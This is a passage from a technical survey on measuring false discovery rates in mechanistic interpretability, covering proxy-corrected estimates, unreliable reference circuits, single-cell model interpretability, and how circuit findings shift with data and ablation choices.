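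### Correcting a proxy with a random sample

Unlabelled edges can also help a researcher who has validated a random sample of the reported list. Suppose there is a proxy, meaning a verdict on each edge that is cheap but sometimes wrong, such as the result of patching with ten sentence pairs instead of thousands. The proxy's average over a long list is precise but may be biased, while the validated sample is unbiased but small. Prediction-powered inference combines them:

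estimated false share = average proxy verdict on the unvalidated edges + average of (truth − proxy) on the validated edges.

A verdict is 1 if the edge is false and 0 if it is real. Suppose the proxy labels 30% of 1,000 reported edges false. Another 100 edges are drawn at random from the same list and validated. The proxy labels 28 of them false, but validation shows that 35 are. The proxy underestimates the share of false edges in this sample by 7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 30% + 7% = 37%.

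The gain in precision depends on how often the two verdicts disagree on individual edges. Suppose they disagree on 15 of the 100, with 11 false edges that the proxy called real and 4 real ones that it called false. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance as the proxy's variance divided by the number of unvalidated edges, plus the variance of the differences divided by the number of validated ones:

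(0.30 × 0.70)/1,000 + (0.15 − 0.07²)/100 = 0.00166.

The standard error is the square root of this, 4.1 points. Validation alone has a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65/100), or 4.8 points. To reach 4.1 without the proxy, the researcher would have to validate 137 edges, so the 1,000 extra verdicts replace only 37 validations. Even with unlimited verdicts, the standard error would fall only to 3.8 points, because the correction still comes from 100 edges.

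Song, Kluger and colleagues note in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) that survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator". The formula works even if the proxy is inaccurate, provided three other conditions hold.

- The validated edges are a random sample of the list.
- Nobody used them to build the proxy.
- The proxy gives a verdict on every edge.

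The second condition is easy to break by accident, for example by choosing the proxy's cut-off to maximise its agreement with the 100 validated edges. The proxy then looks more accurate on those edges than it is elsewhere, and the correction is too small. When Song and colleagues used the same houses to train and to correct a predictor of house prices from satellite images, the confidence intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often. One remedy is to divide the validated edges into several parts and judge each part with a proxy tuned on the others.

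As with validation alone, weights can correct for unequal chances of selection, but not for selection that depended on the edges' unknown status.

### How good a proxy has to be

The table uses the same counts as the example (the proxy labels 28 edges false and validation labels 35 false) and varies only how often the two disagree. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Disagreements in 100 edges | Validation alone | With the proxy | With a tuned proxy |
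|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 23 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 31 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 4.6 |

At 23 disagreements, the plain correction is already worse than ignoring the proxy. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the proxy's verdicts by a factor λ determined from the data. Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 gives the estimate from validation alone.

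For a yes-or-no proxy, tuning amounts to a simple calculation. Of the 28 validated edges that the proxy called false, 24 were false, and of the 72 that it called real, 11 were false. Over all 1,100 edges, the proxy called 328 false and 772 real. The expected number of false edges is therefore

328 × 24/28 + 772 × 11/72 ≈ 399,

which is 36% of the list, with a standard error of 3.7 points.

Chen, Guo and Li derive a rule of thumb for planning that, with many unlabelled cases, tuning reduces the number of validations needed by a fraction R², the squared correlation between the proxy and the truth. In the example, R² is 0.44, so a researcher with a very long list would need 44% fewer validations. They also show that no method can gain more from such a proxy without further assumptions.

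*PPI++* describes tuning as essentially never worse than either alternative, but this depends on having enough validated cases to choose λ well. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data with n validated cases, the tuned estimate is better than validation alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.10 for 100 validated cases and 0.24 for 20. Verdicts on edges are not normally distributed, so these values are only a rough guide.

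The fewer false edges a list contains, the more accurate the proxy must be. The plain correction helps only if the proxy disagrees with the labels at a rate below roughly f(1 − f), where f is the share of edges that are actually false. This limit is about 23% for a list that is 35% false, as in the table, and about 5% for a list that is 5% false. A proxy that is wrong about 15% of edges would therefore make the estimate for the second list less precise, unless the researcher tunes the correction.

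Sometimes a usable proxy requires no additional experiments. In the running example, the researcher could call every reported edge false unless it also exceeds the stricter threshold. Of the 546 edges, this proxy classifies 90% as false and misclassifies 7%. If the researcher validated 100 randomly chosen edges, using the proxy would reduce the standard error of the list's estimated false share from 3.1 to 2.4 percentage points.

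### Corrections to attribution scores

The closest application to network components corrects estimated effect sizes, not the share of false claims. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) estimates an attention head's average effect over many prompts. It adds the head's average attribution score to the average difference between the exact patching effect and the score, measured on separate calibration prompts. This is the prediction-powered formula applied to effects instead of verdicts.

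The correction used 1,600 exact measurements from 50 groups of calibration prompts and was tested on 100 other groups. On a fact-completion task, it reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Averaging the same exact measurements without the scores gave 6 to 15 times as much error as the corrected scores, across all the tasks and models tested. The scores were biased, but the bias in each head's scores was similar from prompt to prompt, so a few measurements were enough to estimate it.

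On the indirect-object task, however, the correction increased the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%, probably because the measurements were not a random sample. Zhang and colleagues measured the heads with the largest scores on each calibration prompt, so a head's measured errors came mostly from prompts on which its score was unusually large.

In a second experiment, which shows the effect of sampling more directly, they estimated the effects of all 14,336 neurons in an MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B on a single prompt, with 256 exact measurements. They used 64 of these on neurons drawn from across the range of scores and shifted all unmeasured scores by the median error of those 64. They used the other 192 on the neurons with the largest scores. This reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest scores. Computing the shift from the 256 top-scoring neurons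 instead made the estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled the error on the indirect-object task in Gemma.

A false share is an average, so correcting it requires the average difference between the proxy and the truth. Zhang and colleagues also use the average difference when they correct average effects. In the example with 100 validated edges, the proxy and the truth agree on 85, so the median difference is zero and using it would leave the estimate at 30%.

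*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) multiplies the scores instead of shifting them. Saturation made the true effects of large interventions smaller than their attribution scores, so the paper uses a few exact measurements to fit one scaling factor for all the scores. It treats this factor as an approximation and checks the error on interventions left out of the fit. If the error is still too large, the researcher has to use a more detailed method.

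Effect estimates can become more accurate on average without producing fewer false claims. In one of Zhang and colleagues' settings, a variant of their method reduced the average error by 11% but identified 97.0% of the ten largest effects, down from 99.2%. A researcher who classifies edges by whether their corrected score exceeds δ therefore still needs a random validated sample to estimate how many classifications are wrong.

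Corrected scores, such as those from Zhang and Wang's second-order correction, could still be good proxies. Scores based only on observing a network may be much weaker proxies. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) considers interventions that push activations in a direction in which they never vary on natural prompts. In general, no score based on observation alone can determine the size or even the sign of such an intervention's effect. Prediction-powered estimates would remain valid with such a proxy, but nearly all the information would have to come from the validated edges.

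## Where ground truths mislead

To estimate an FDR from validated cases, researchers compare reported edges with a reference set of edges whose status they believe they know. If those labels are wrong, the estimate is wrong too, and a larger sample doesn't help. The reference set may omit real edges or describe only one of several circuits that work equally well. It may also come from networks unlike the one under study, or describe something outside the network.

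### Incomplete references

Suppose that a method reports 100 edges, of which 60 are real, but that the reference lists only half of the real ones. Then 30 edges match the reference and 70 appear false, although only 40 are. If the reference also lists a fifth of the 40 false edges by mistake, the number that appear false falls to 62. In general, let f be the true false share, c the share of the real reported edges that the reference lists, and e the share of the false ones that it lists by mistake. Then

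apparent false share = (1 − c)(1 − f) + (1 − e)f.

A researcher who knew c and e could solve this equation for f, but nobody knows either value for the hand-traced circuits used to score ACDC. Conmy and colleagues expected those circuits to contain both kinds of error.

The two errors can also cancel out. In the earlier example, a hypothetical method reported 520 of the 1,041 hand-traced edges of the indirect-object circuit and 310 other edges, for an apparent false share of 37%. If the tracers had missed 200 real edges and the method found half of them, the actual false share would be 210 of 830, or 25%. If a fifth of the hand-traced edges were also unnecessary, so that 104 of the 520 matches were false, the share would rise to 38%. That is close to the first estimate, even though about 200 of the 830 reported edges were labeled incorrectly.

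A reference can omit components systematically. Some heads in the indirect-object circuit work against the right answer, and Conmy and colleagues could not recover them when their algorithm optimised the logit difference. A reference built by such a search would omit these heads, and if another method found them, they would be counted as false discoveries.

The simplest remedy is to test a random sample of the apparent errors, which takes far less work than completing the reference. If a researcher patches 28 of the 70 unmatched edges and 12 turn out to be real, then about 30 of the 70 are real and the estimate returns to 40%.

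### Several explanations of one small network

Completing the reference doesn't help if more than one answer is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

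They searched in two ways, the first of which started with circuits. They ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each one, they then looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the activations. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

The second search starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could carry out its intermediate steps. To pass, a group of neurons must affect the output exactly as its corresponding step would when both are given their values from another input. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 placements of their steps that passed perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm.

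These counts overstate the number of separate mechanisms. A circuit qualified even if it contained unnecessary connections, so some of the 85 may be other circuits in the set with connections added. But the two algorithms have different intermediate steps, and the test could not show which one the network uses.

The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates, so language models, which perform many tasks, may be less ambiguous than their size suggests. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, though those layers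 were about as small as the toy networks. They accept that the problem might not arise in large language models, but say that anyone who believes this has to show why.

### Two circuits with few edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found more than one circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They used gradient descent to choose a small set of edges that performs the task when every other edge is set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing those edges.

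The two sets have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, out of about 32,500. Each ranks the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence, yet they share only 96 edges. If the first set were the reference, 93% of the edges in the second would count as false, and if the second were the reference, 92% of the edges in the first would. Chen and colleagues therefore object to benchmarks that score a method against a single correct circuit.

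Although the searches don't settle on one circuit, they evidently favour some parts of the network. The paper describes the overlap as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. Over 20 searches, the sets had 11 edges in common and covered 7,382 between them, whereas 20 random sets of the same average size would have no common edge and cover about 14,000.

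It is also unclear whether the intact model works in all these ways. Setting the other edges to zero shows what a set of edges can do alone, in conditions that never occur in normal use. Starting from the 11 common edges, Chen and colleagues found three that achieve 86.7% accuracy on their own. They lead from the input through the first MLP and the value of head 10.7 to the output. But Wang and colleagues had found that head 10.7 lowers the logits of the names it attends to. With nothing feeding its query and key, it should attend to all positions equally, and so lower the logit of "John" twice and that of "Mary" once. That would give the right answer most of the time, but it is probably not how the intact model does the task.

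The intact model depends on these three edges in some way. Removing any one of them left its accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A scan that tests one edge at a time would therefore miss all three. However, none of them is strictly necessary. When Chen and colleagues treated the two possible orders of names in a sentence as separate tasks, they found working circuits that used none of the three edges.

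### Alternative groups of neurons

Yavuz asked the same question about neurons, extending the *Lion King* experiment to other two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" Patching twelve selected neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("France") to the final one in 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, while patching twelve random neurons did so in none.

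Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every subset. In 8 of the 28 cases, a single neuron was enough to change the preferred answer. In many cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change it.

| Model | Cases in which all twelve neurons change the answer | Of these, cases with two separate groups that each suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
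| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate groups were more common when the model's final answer had a small lead. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead of less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact contrast may not replicate. The counts also cover only the twelve selected neurons, and other neurons could provide further alternatives.

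Much of this follows from the neurons' effects roughly adding up. The effect of a group was close to a scaled sum of its neurons' separate effects, which accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation in the median case. If the right answer leads by 2.5 logits and each of six neurons can reduce the lead by 1, any three of them are enough to change the answer, so there are 20 smallest groups. If one of these groups is treated as the ground truth, the group made up of the other three neurons would be scored as 100% false, although all six neurons have the same effect.

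A group of neurons found on one question is also a poor reference for a different question. The subsets kept almost the same ranking when the question was rephrased. Patching the same twelve neurons typically removed more than 150% of the final answer's lead on the question they were found on, which put the intermediate answer ahead, but only 9% to 18% on other questions.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

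One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic view, which counts an explanation as good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. They cite a dispute over a method that finds directions in activation space. Critics argued that the method's interventions might activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders answered in part that the method still predicted and controlled the model's behaviour. Similarly, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Chen and colleagues also consider the circuits found by searches to be meaningful, as long as nobody takes one of them for the only mechanism.

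On the pragmatic view, a claim is false when its prediction fails, so an FDR should count failed predictions rather than mismatches with a reference circuit. This standard suits someone who wants to steer a model better than someone who wants to remove a behaviour, because deleting one sufficient circuit may leave another that can produce the same behaviour.

For claims about single edges, much of the problem disappears if the claim is that patching the edge has an effect larger than δ. Such a claim is true or false even when there are several circuits and therefore no definite answer to whether the edge belongs to "the circuit". Redundancy still matters because noising and denoising can give different results, but the researcher can state which one the claim refers to. The rival algorithms in the XOR network are a harder problem, because they predict the same results for the interventions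 used to test them.

### From built networks to trained ones

InterpBench removes much of this uncertainty by training networks to follow a chosen circuit. An error rate measured on these networks is useful for other networks only if methods make mistakes about as often on both. Gupta and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the InterpBench networks are realistic.

They compared one weight matrix across a compiled network, their own network, and one trained in the ordinary way, all on a task that asks for the fraction of earlier tokens that are "x". The weights in their network and the ordinarily trained one had very similar distributions, while those in the compiled network looked quite different.

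InterpBench also ran ACDC, a search method, at many thresholds on ordinary, compiled and InterpBench networks, replaced the output of each component ACDC rejected with its average, and measured the remaining accuracy. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, accuracy in the ordinary network correlated more strongly with accuracy in the InterpBench network than with accuracy in the compiled one.

This is decent evidence that InterpBench is more realistic than compiled networks. But the ordinary networks in these comparisons were also small and trained on a single algorithmic task, so the results are weak evidence about language models. The comparisons also did not measure false positive rates, which would have required knowing the ordinary networks' circuits.

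Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very small and have one circuit each, whereas a language model does many things at once. They still see the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, because a method that fails on such simple networks won't give faithful results on the largest models. That is a fair argument for rejecting methods, but it gives no reason to expect that a method with few errors on InterpBench will have few elsewhere. For that purpose, the benchmark is closer to a best case. Even the argument for rejection is weaker for methods that use gradients, which might do better on a language model because InterpBench networks have unusually small gradients.

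### How far a small error moves the estimate

The running example shows what is at stake. The scan reported 5.75% of its 9,500 candidates. That figure is a plain count, and it stays the same whatever the researcher assumes about the method. The false positive rate, a, has to come from validated absent edges, perhaps in built networks. If power is 80%, the formulas for the base rate and the FDR give these results:

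| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated real edges among the 9,500 | Estimated real edges on the list of 546 | Estimated FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 219 | 175 | 68% |
| 4.5% | 157 | 126 | 77% |
| 5% | 95 | 76 | 86% |
| 5.5% | 32 | 26 | 95% |

If the false positive rate were 5.75%, false positives would account for the whole list, and the FDR would be 100%. Each extra half percentage point adds about 47 expected false reports, and the list has only 76 real edges to begin with.

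Built and trained networks could plausibly differ by this much. InterpBench's idle components are nearly constant, so they may rarely score high by accident. If the method had a false positive rate of 4% on such networks but 5% on GPT-2 small, a researcher who used the first figure would report an FDR of 68% when the true value was 86%. Measuring a rate of 5% to within half a point takes about 7,300 independent edges validated as absent, and even that many would not reveal a difference between the two kinds of network.

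Errors in the assumed power hardly affect the estimated FDR when the reported share is fixed. With a at 5%, lowering the assumed power from 80% to 50% changes the FDR only from 86.1% to 85.5%, though it raises the estimated number of real edges in the network from 95 to 158.

The stricter threshold left a shorter list of 57 edges, but its estimated FDR of about 17% is more robust to moderate errors in the assumed false positive rate. Changing that rate by the same proportions as in the table, from 0.1% to 0.08% or 0.11%, gives an FDR of 13% or 18%.

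### References that describe cells and not the network

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells. They treat genes roughly as a language model treats words, and many researchers hope to learn from their internals which genes regulate which. Researchers usually check a proposed regulatory link against biological evidence, such as TRRUST, a database of known regulators and their targets, or CRISPRi experiments, which turn down one gene and record which others respond.

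Checking claims about a model against databases of gene regulation conflates the claim that one part of the network influences another with the claim that one gene influences another in a cell. A model can contain a real connection that reflects no regulation, and it can lack a connection for regulation that does occur. The databases are also incomplete.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested whether attention weights predict which genes respond in CRISPRi experiments on a line of leukaemia cells. Geneformer's attention weights had an area under the ROC curve of 0.704, compared with 0.703 for plain correlation between the genes' activity and 0.5 for guessing. Ranking target genes by how much their activity varies, while ignoring the regulating gene, gave 0.881. In a test on 559,720 pairs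 of genes, adding attention to a prediction based on such single-gene properties did not improve it.

Some genes respond to almost any disturbance, and a method can score well just by favouring them, so the 0.704 alone does not show that many of the edges were right. Interpretability researchers estimating an FDR should therefore compare a method's matches with those of a baseline that uses no information about pairs.

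Agreement with the database was also a poor guide to which attention heads matter in the model. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they matched TRRUST. Disabling the top 50 did not significantly change how well the model predicted CRISPRi responses, while disabling 20 random heads lowered the score slightly, from 0.704 to 0.697. The heads that best matched TRRUST were, if anything, less important for this task than others.

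A second paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), separates the two claims more clearly because it intervenes on the models. It removes one learned feature at a time and records which later features change. It reports 96,892 edges across four combinations of model, features and cells. A change counted as an edge if, measured on 200 cells, it exceeded half a standard deviation and was consistent across cells. If such changes roughly follow a bell curve, chance alone would produce only a handful of these edges in millions of tests. Few of the edges should therefore be false as claims about total effects inside the models.

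Judged by biological references, the same work looks much worse, and how much worse depends on the reference.

| Biological test | Share that fails |
|---|---|
| The two features share at least one biological label (main Geneformer analysis) | 47% |
| The same test, using features learned from several tissues | 31% |
| A map of known biology links the two features' main processes | 81% |
| The predicted direction of change between two genes matches CRISPRi | 44% |

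The first three rows include only edges whose features both have the necessary labels. None of these shares is an FDR for the network. Training a different set of features on the same model and cells lowered the share from 47% to 31%. The edges in the 81% could reflect errors, new biology or gaps in the map, and Kendiukhov presents them as candidate discoveries.

The last row is the most direct test of regulation, and its failure rate is close to the 50% expected from guessing. If some predictions were right for a good reason and the rest were guesses, only about 13% would be in the first group. Predicted and real effect sizes had a correlation of just 0.038. Of 599 genes tested, 36 had predicted targets that responded unusually often at p < 0.05, when chance would give about 30. Kendiukhov concludes that the models mostly encode which genes are active together rather than which ones control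 others. An edge can therefore be real in the model but poor evidence about regulation in cells.

Research on gene networks shows that a better statistical procedure doesn't remove this kind of error. *Transcriptome data are insufficient to control false discoveries in regulatory network inference* (2024) uses knockoffs to infer regulation directly from gene activity, without a neural network. The method allows for indirect regulation and nonlinear effects, and it includes an adjustment meant to estimate the FDR correctly even against an incomplete reference. The observed FDR was still higher than the reported FDR, both against experiments that show where regulators bind to DNA and against other references.

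They conclude that unmeasured confounding is a major cause. If an unrecorded factor, such as a cell's response to stress, raises the activity of two genes, the genes vary together even if neither regulates the other. Knockoffs limit false claims of dependence among the measured variables, so this pair counts as a correct finding under the procedure, even though a biologist looking for regulation would consider it false.

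Patching avoids this problem inside a neural network, but it shows only what the network does. Models such as Geneformer learned from observed gene activity, so an unrecorded factor in the cells can create a real connection in the model that does not exist in the cells.

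## How far findings depend on data and analysis choices

When no reference set is good enough to score a method against, researchers can still repeat an analysis with new prompts, another kind of ablation or a different search method and see which findings change. What they can learn about false discoveries this way depends mainly on whether the errors in the repeated analyses are independent.

### What repeated scans can reveal

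In the running example, one scan of 9,500 pairs finds 546 edges, and 86% of them are false. If the researcher repeats the scan on new sentence pairs, and all errors come from random variation in which sentence pairs are sampled, each real edge again has an 80% chance of passing and each absent edge a 5% chance. About 61 real and 24 absent edges pass both scans, so only 28% of the edges found twice are false.

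With a third scan, the researcher could even estimate the FDR without any validated cases. About 546 edges pass any one scan, 84 pass any given pair of scans, and 50 pass all three. The base rate π, power b and false positive rate a then have to satisfy

πb + (1 − π)a = 546/9,500,

πb² + (1 − π)a² = 84/9,500,

πb³ + (1 − π)a³ = 50/9,500.

The only solution in which b exceeds a is roughly 1%, 80% and 5%, which are the true values.

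Suppose instead that the false reports come from a bias in the method, so that the same 470 absent edges score high whichever sentences are used. The table compares the two cases. The Jaccard index is the number of edges on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Cause of the false reports | Edges that pass both scans | Jaccard index | False share of the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck of the draw | 84 | 0.08 | 28% |
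| Bias in the method | 531 | 0.95 | 89% |

The biased scans agree with each other almost perfectly but are much less trustworthy. The three equations would give them a false discovery rate below 1%, although the actual rate is still 86%.

Disagreement between analyses proves that at least one is wrong only if their claims contradict each other. If ten analyses give ten incompatible answers to the same question, at least nine are wrong. Two different lists of edges seldom contradict each other, because an edge on only one list may be real and the other analysis may have missed it. Analyses with different settings may also be answering different questions.

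### Ablation details and faithfulness

Researchers first noticed this problem in faithfulness scores. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then retested the indirect-object circuit of Wang and colleagues. Wang's team had replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages at specific token positions, and found that the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

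Replacing edges instead of whole heads raised the median score to well over 100%, even though this method is closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit. Ablating at every token position lowered the score, and some methods produced scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages. On a few individual sentences it reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference on them was close to zero.

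Some of these results differ because the experiments test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with the compiled network that computes the fraction of tokens that are "x". Its attention head uses the position of each token, which it gets from the input along one edge. Positions are the same for every input, so swapping that edge's activation between inputs changes nothing, and the edge appears to be unused. Zeroing the activation destroys the position information and reveals that the head depends on the edge.

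Conmy and colleagues had included this edge in their reference circuit but searched with swaps, so their algorithm appeared to miss a real edge. When Miller and colleagues defined the reference by swaps as well, all three search methods they tried recovered the circuit perfectly, so the apparent errors came entirely from the mismatch between reference and search. Likewise, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the indirect-object circuit to include whatever decides that a name should come next, while mean ablation suits one who takes that decision for granted.

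### Resampled and paraphrased prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when only the data change. They measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small exactly, by patching it on one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For attribution scores, which approximate these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise.

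These figures describe single prompts, and averages vary much less. Over 100 independent prompts, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, or about 5% of the mean for exact effects and 10% or more for attribution scores. That is accurate enough to distinguish a strong edge from one with no effect. But a circuit search keeps only edges above a cut-off, and if many edges score close to it, small errors affect which of those edges it keeps.

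Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to test how unstable the selected circuits are. They created 100 datasets, each the same size as the original, by sampling its prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They then ran the gradient method EAP-IG on each dataset to find a circuit. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

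| Model and task | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, indirect object | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, comparing years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, comparing years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

If two circuits have the same number of edges, an index of 0.67 means they share 80% of them, and 0.39 means they share 56%. On a third task, subject-verb agreement, GPT-2's circuit was the same every time.

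The bootstrap figures are suspiciously low. Resampling is meant to imitate drawing new data, so the first two columns should be similar. The bootstrap circuits were also much worse. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task, they disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new prompts. The runs probably differed in something besides the resampling, perhaps the number of prompts, so the bootstrap figures may exaggerate how much circuits depend on the sample.

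The circuits found also depended on the search settings. Méloux and colleagues ran seven variants of attribution patching on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On the year task, six of the seven circuits had practically the same error rate, about 20%, but their overlap with the most typical circuit was as low as 0.09. On the indirect-object task, the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, and their outputs differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. Few researchers would publish such circuits, so their instability is weak evidence about published claims.

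In GPT-2 small, varying everything at once produced 330 circuits for the year task. Of the 32,491 possible edges, nearly 99% were absent from every circuit. But of the 464 that appeared in at least one, only 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and seven in more than 70%.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. This is a reasonable test of reproducibility, although the biased scans above would pass it easily. Méloux and colleagues also caution that instability doesn't prove that several explanations fit equally well, because limited data and approximation errors can also cause it.

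### A grid of 18,480 analyses

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts who used circuit discovery for this purpose would give the same account. The test case was GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Mahale preregistered 18,480 analyses, which combined seven search objectives with various ablation methods, corrupted prompts, metrics, size thresholds, prompt formats and random seeds. Every option came from a published implementation.

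Fewer than half of the planned analyses produced a claim. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 analyses. In 52.3% of those, no circuit met the threshold, which left 7,561. Almost every analysis that used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit, produced a claim, but 78% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone, did not. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%.

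A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where the behaviour mainly happens (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed). A claim "flips" if two analyses give different statements. If n_c of the N analyses give statement c, the flip rate is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

the probability that two analyses picked at random disagree.

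| Pairs of analyses | What the statement covers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | Layers and size | 73% |
| Same metric | Layers and size | 59% |
| All | Layers only | 57% |
| Same circuit size | Layers only | 27% |
| Random circuits of the same size | Layers only | 38% |

The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41% of the analyses, and the second most common, "late layers, sparse", from 28%. Both may be right, because the circuits range from 10 edges to 10,000. The ten most important edges may well lie in late layers while most of the components that contribute something lie in early ones. If all the analyses had instead addressed a single question with one right answer, at least 59% of them would have been wrong.

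The 27% is therefore the fairer measure of disagreement, but it averages very different cases. The flip rate was between 34% and 58% for circuits of up to 2,000 edges and zero for larger ones, which all produced the same statement. Differences in size also partly explain why the median pairwise Jaccard index between circuits was only 0.04. For example, a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an index of 0.001 with it.

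Fixing the metric reduced disagreement more than fixing any other registered choice. Fixing the random seed, which determines the sample of prompts, reduced the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points. On this task, at least, an analyst's choices affected the claim far more than the sample did. Trying several of these settings and reporting only the most appealing result would raise the risk of a false claim, much as stopping a test early does.

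Mahale studied one model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160M was registered but had not been run when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Different circuits with the same performance

Instability can also lead to false claims about mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence of unrelated words and later has to continue it. They made five versions of the task, four with words from different frequency bands, from rare to very common, and one with a natural mix. They ran the search algorithm ACDC three times per version in each of five Pythia models, drawing new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

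Circuits for rare and common words had different edges, and those for rare words were larger in four of the five models. Repeated runs suggest that the models do not handle rare words by a separate mechanism, although a researcher with only one circuit per frequency band might have concluded that they do. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. Between 87% and 93% of the edges that seemed specific to one band appeared in only one of its three runs.

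The band-specific edges also improved accuracy almost as much on other bands as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five versions and added those found for only one. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the edges came from and by 73 points on the others. Circuits also worked about as well on data from another run as on data from their own, with a ratio of accuracies between 0.99 and 1.02. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the circuits in these models differed in both structure and function.

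Mahale's results seem to suggest the opposite. The circuits in that study got similar shares of prompts right, but their agreement on which prompts they got right was barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015). In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, as these roughly were, would agree on 82% by chance. The better evidence for a single mechanism is that edges transferred between bands and that activations could be swapped between them.

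Bayat Makou and colleagues also found one way a bad list of edges can get a good score. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every output of any component that has at least one selected edge, so the score includes the effects of edges that the search rejected. For the edges common to all five versions, this method raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, compared with keeping only the selected edges. A high score from this test supports claims about components but is poor evidence for claims about edges.

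### Bootstrap edge selection

If an edge appears in only some repetitions, an obvious remedy is to drop it. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small had positive attribution scores in some samples of indirect-object prompts and negative scores in others. Their filter computes each edge's score on τ bootstrap datasets, takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those scores, and forms the interval

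μ ± 1.96 × σ/√τ.

It keeps the edge only if the whole interval lies on one side of a threshold.

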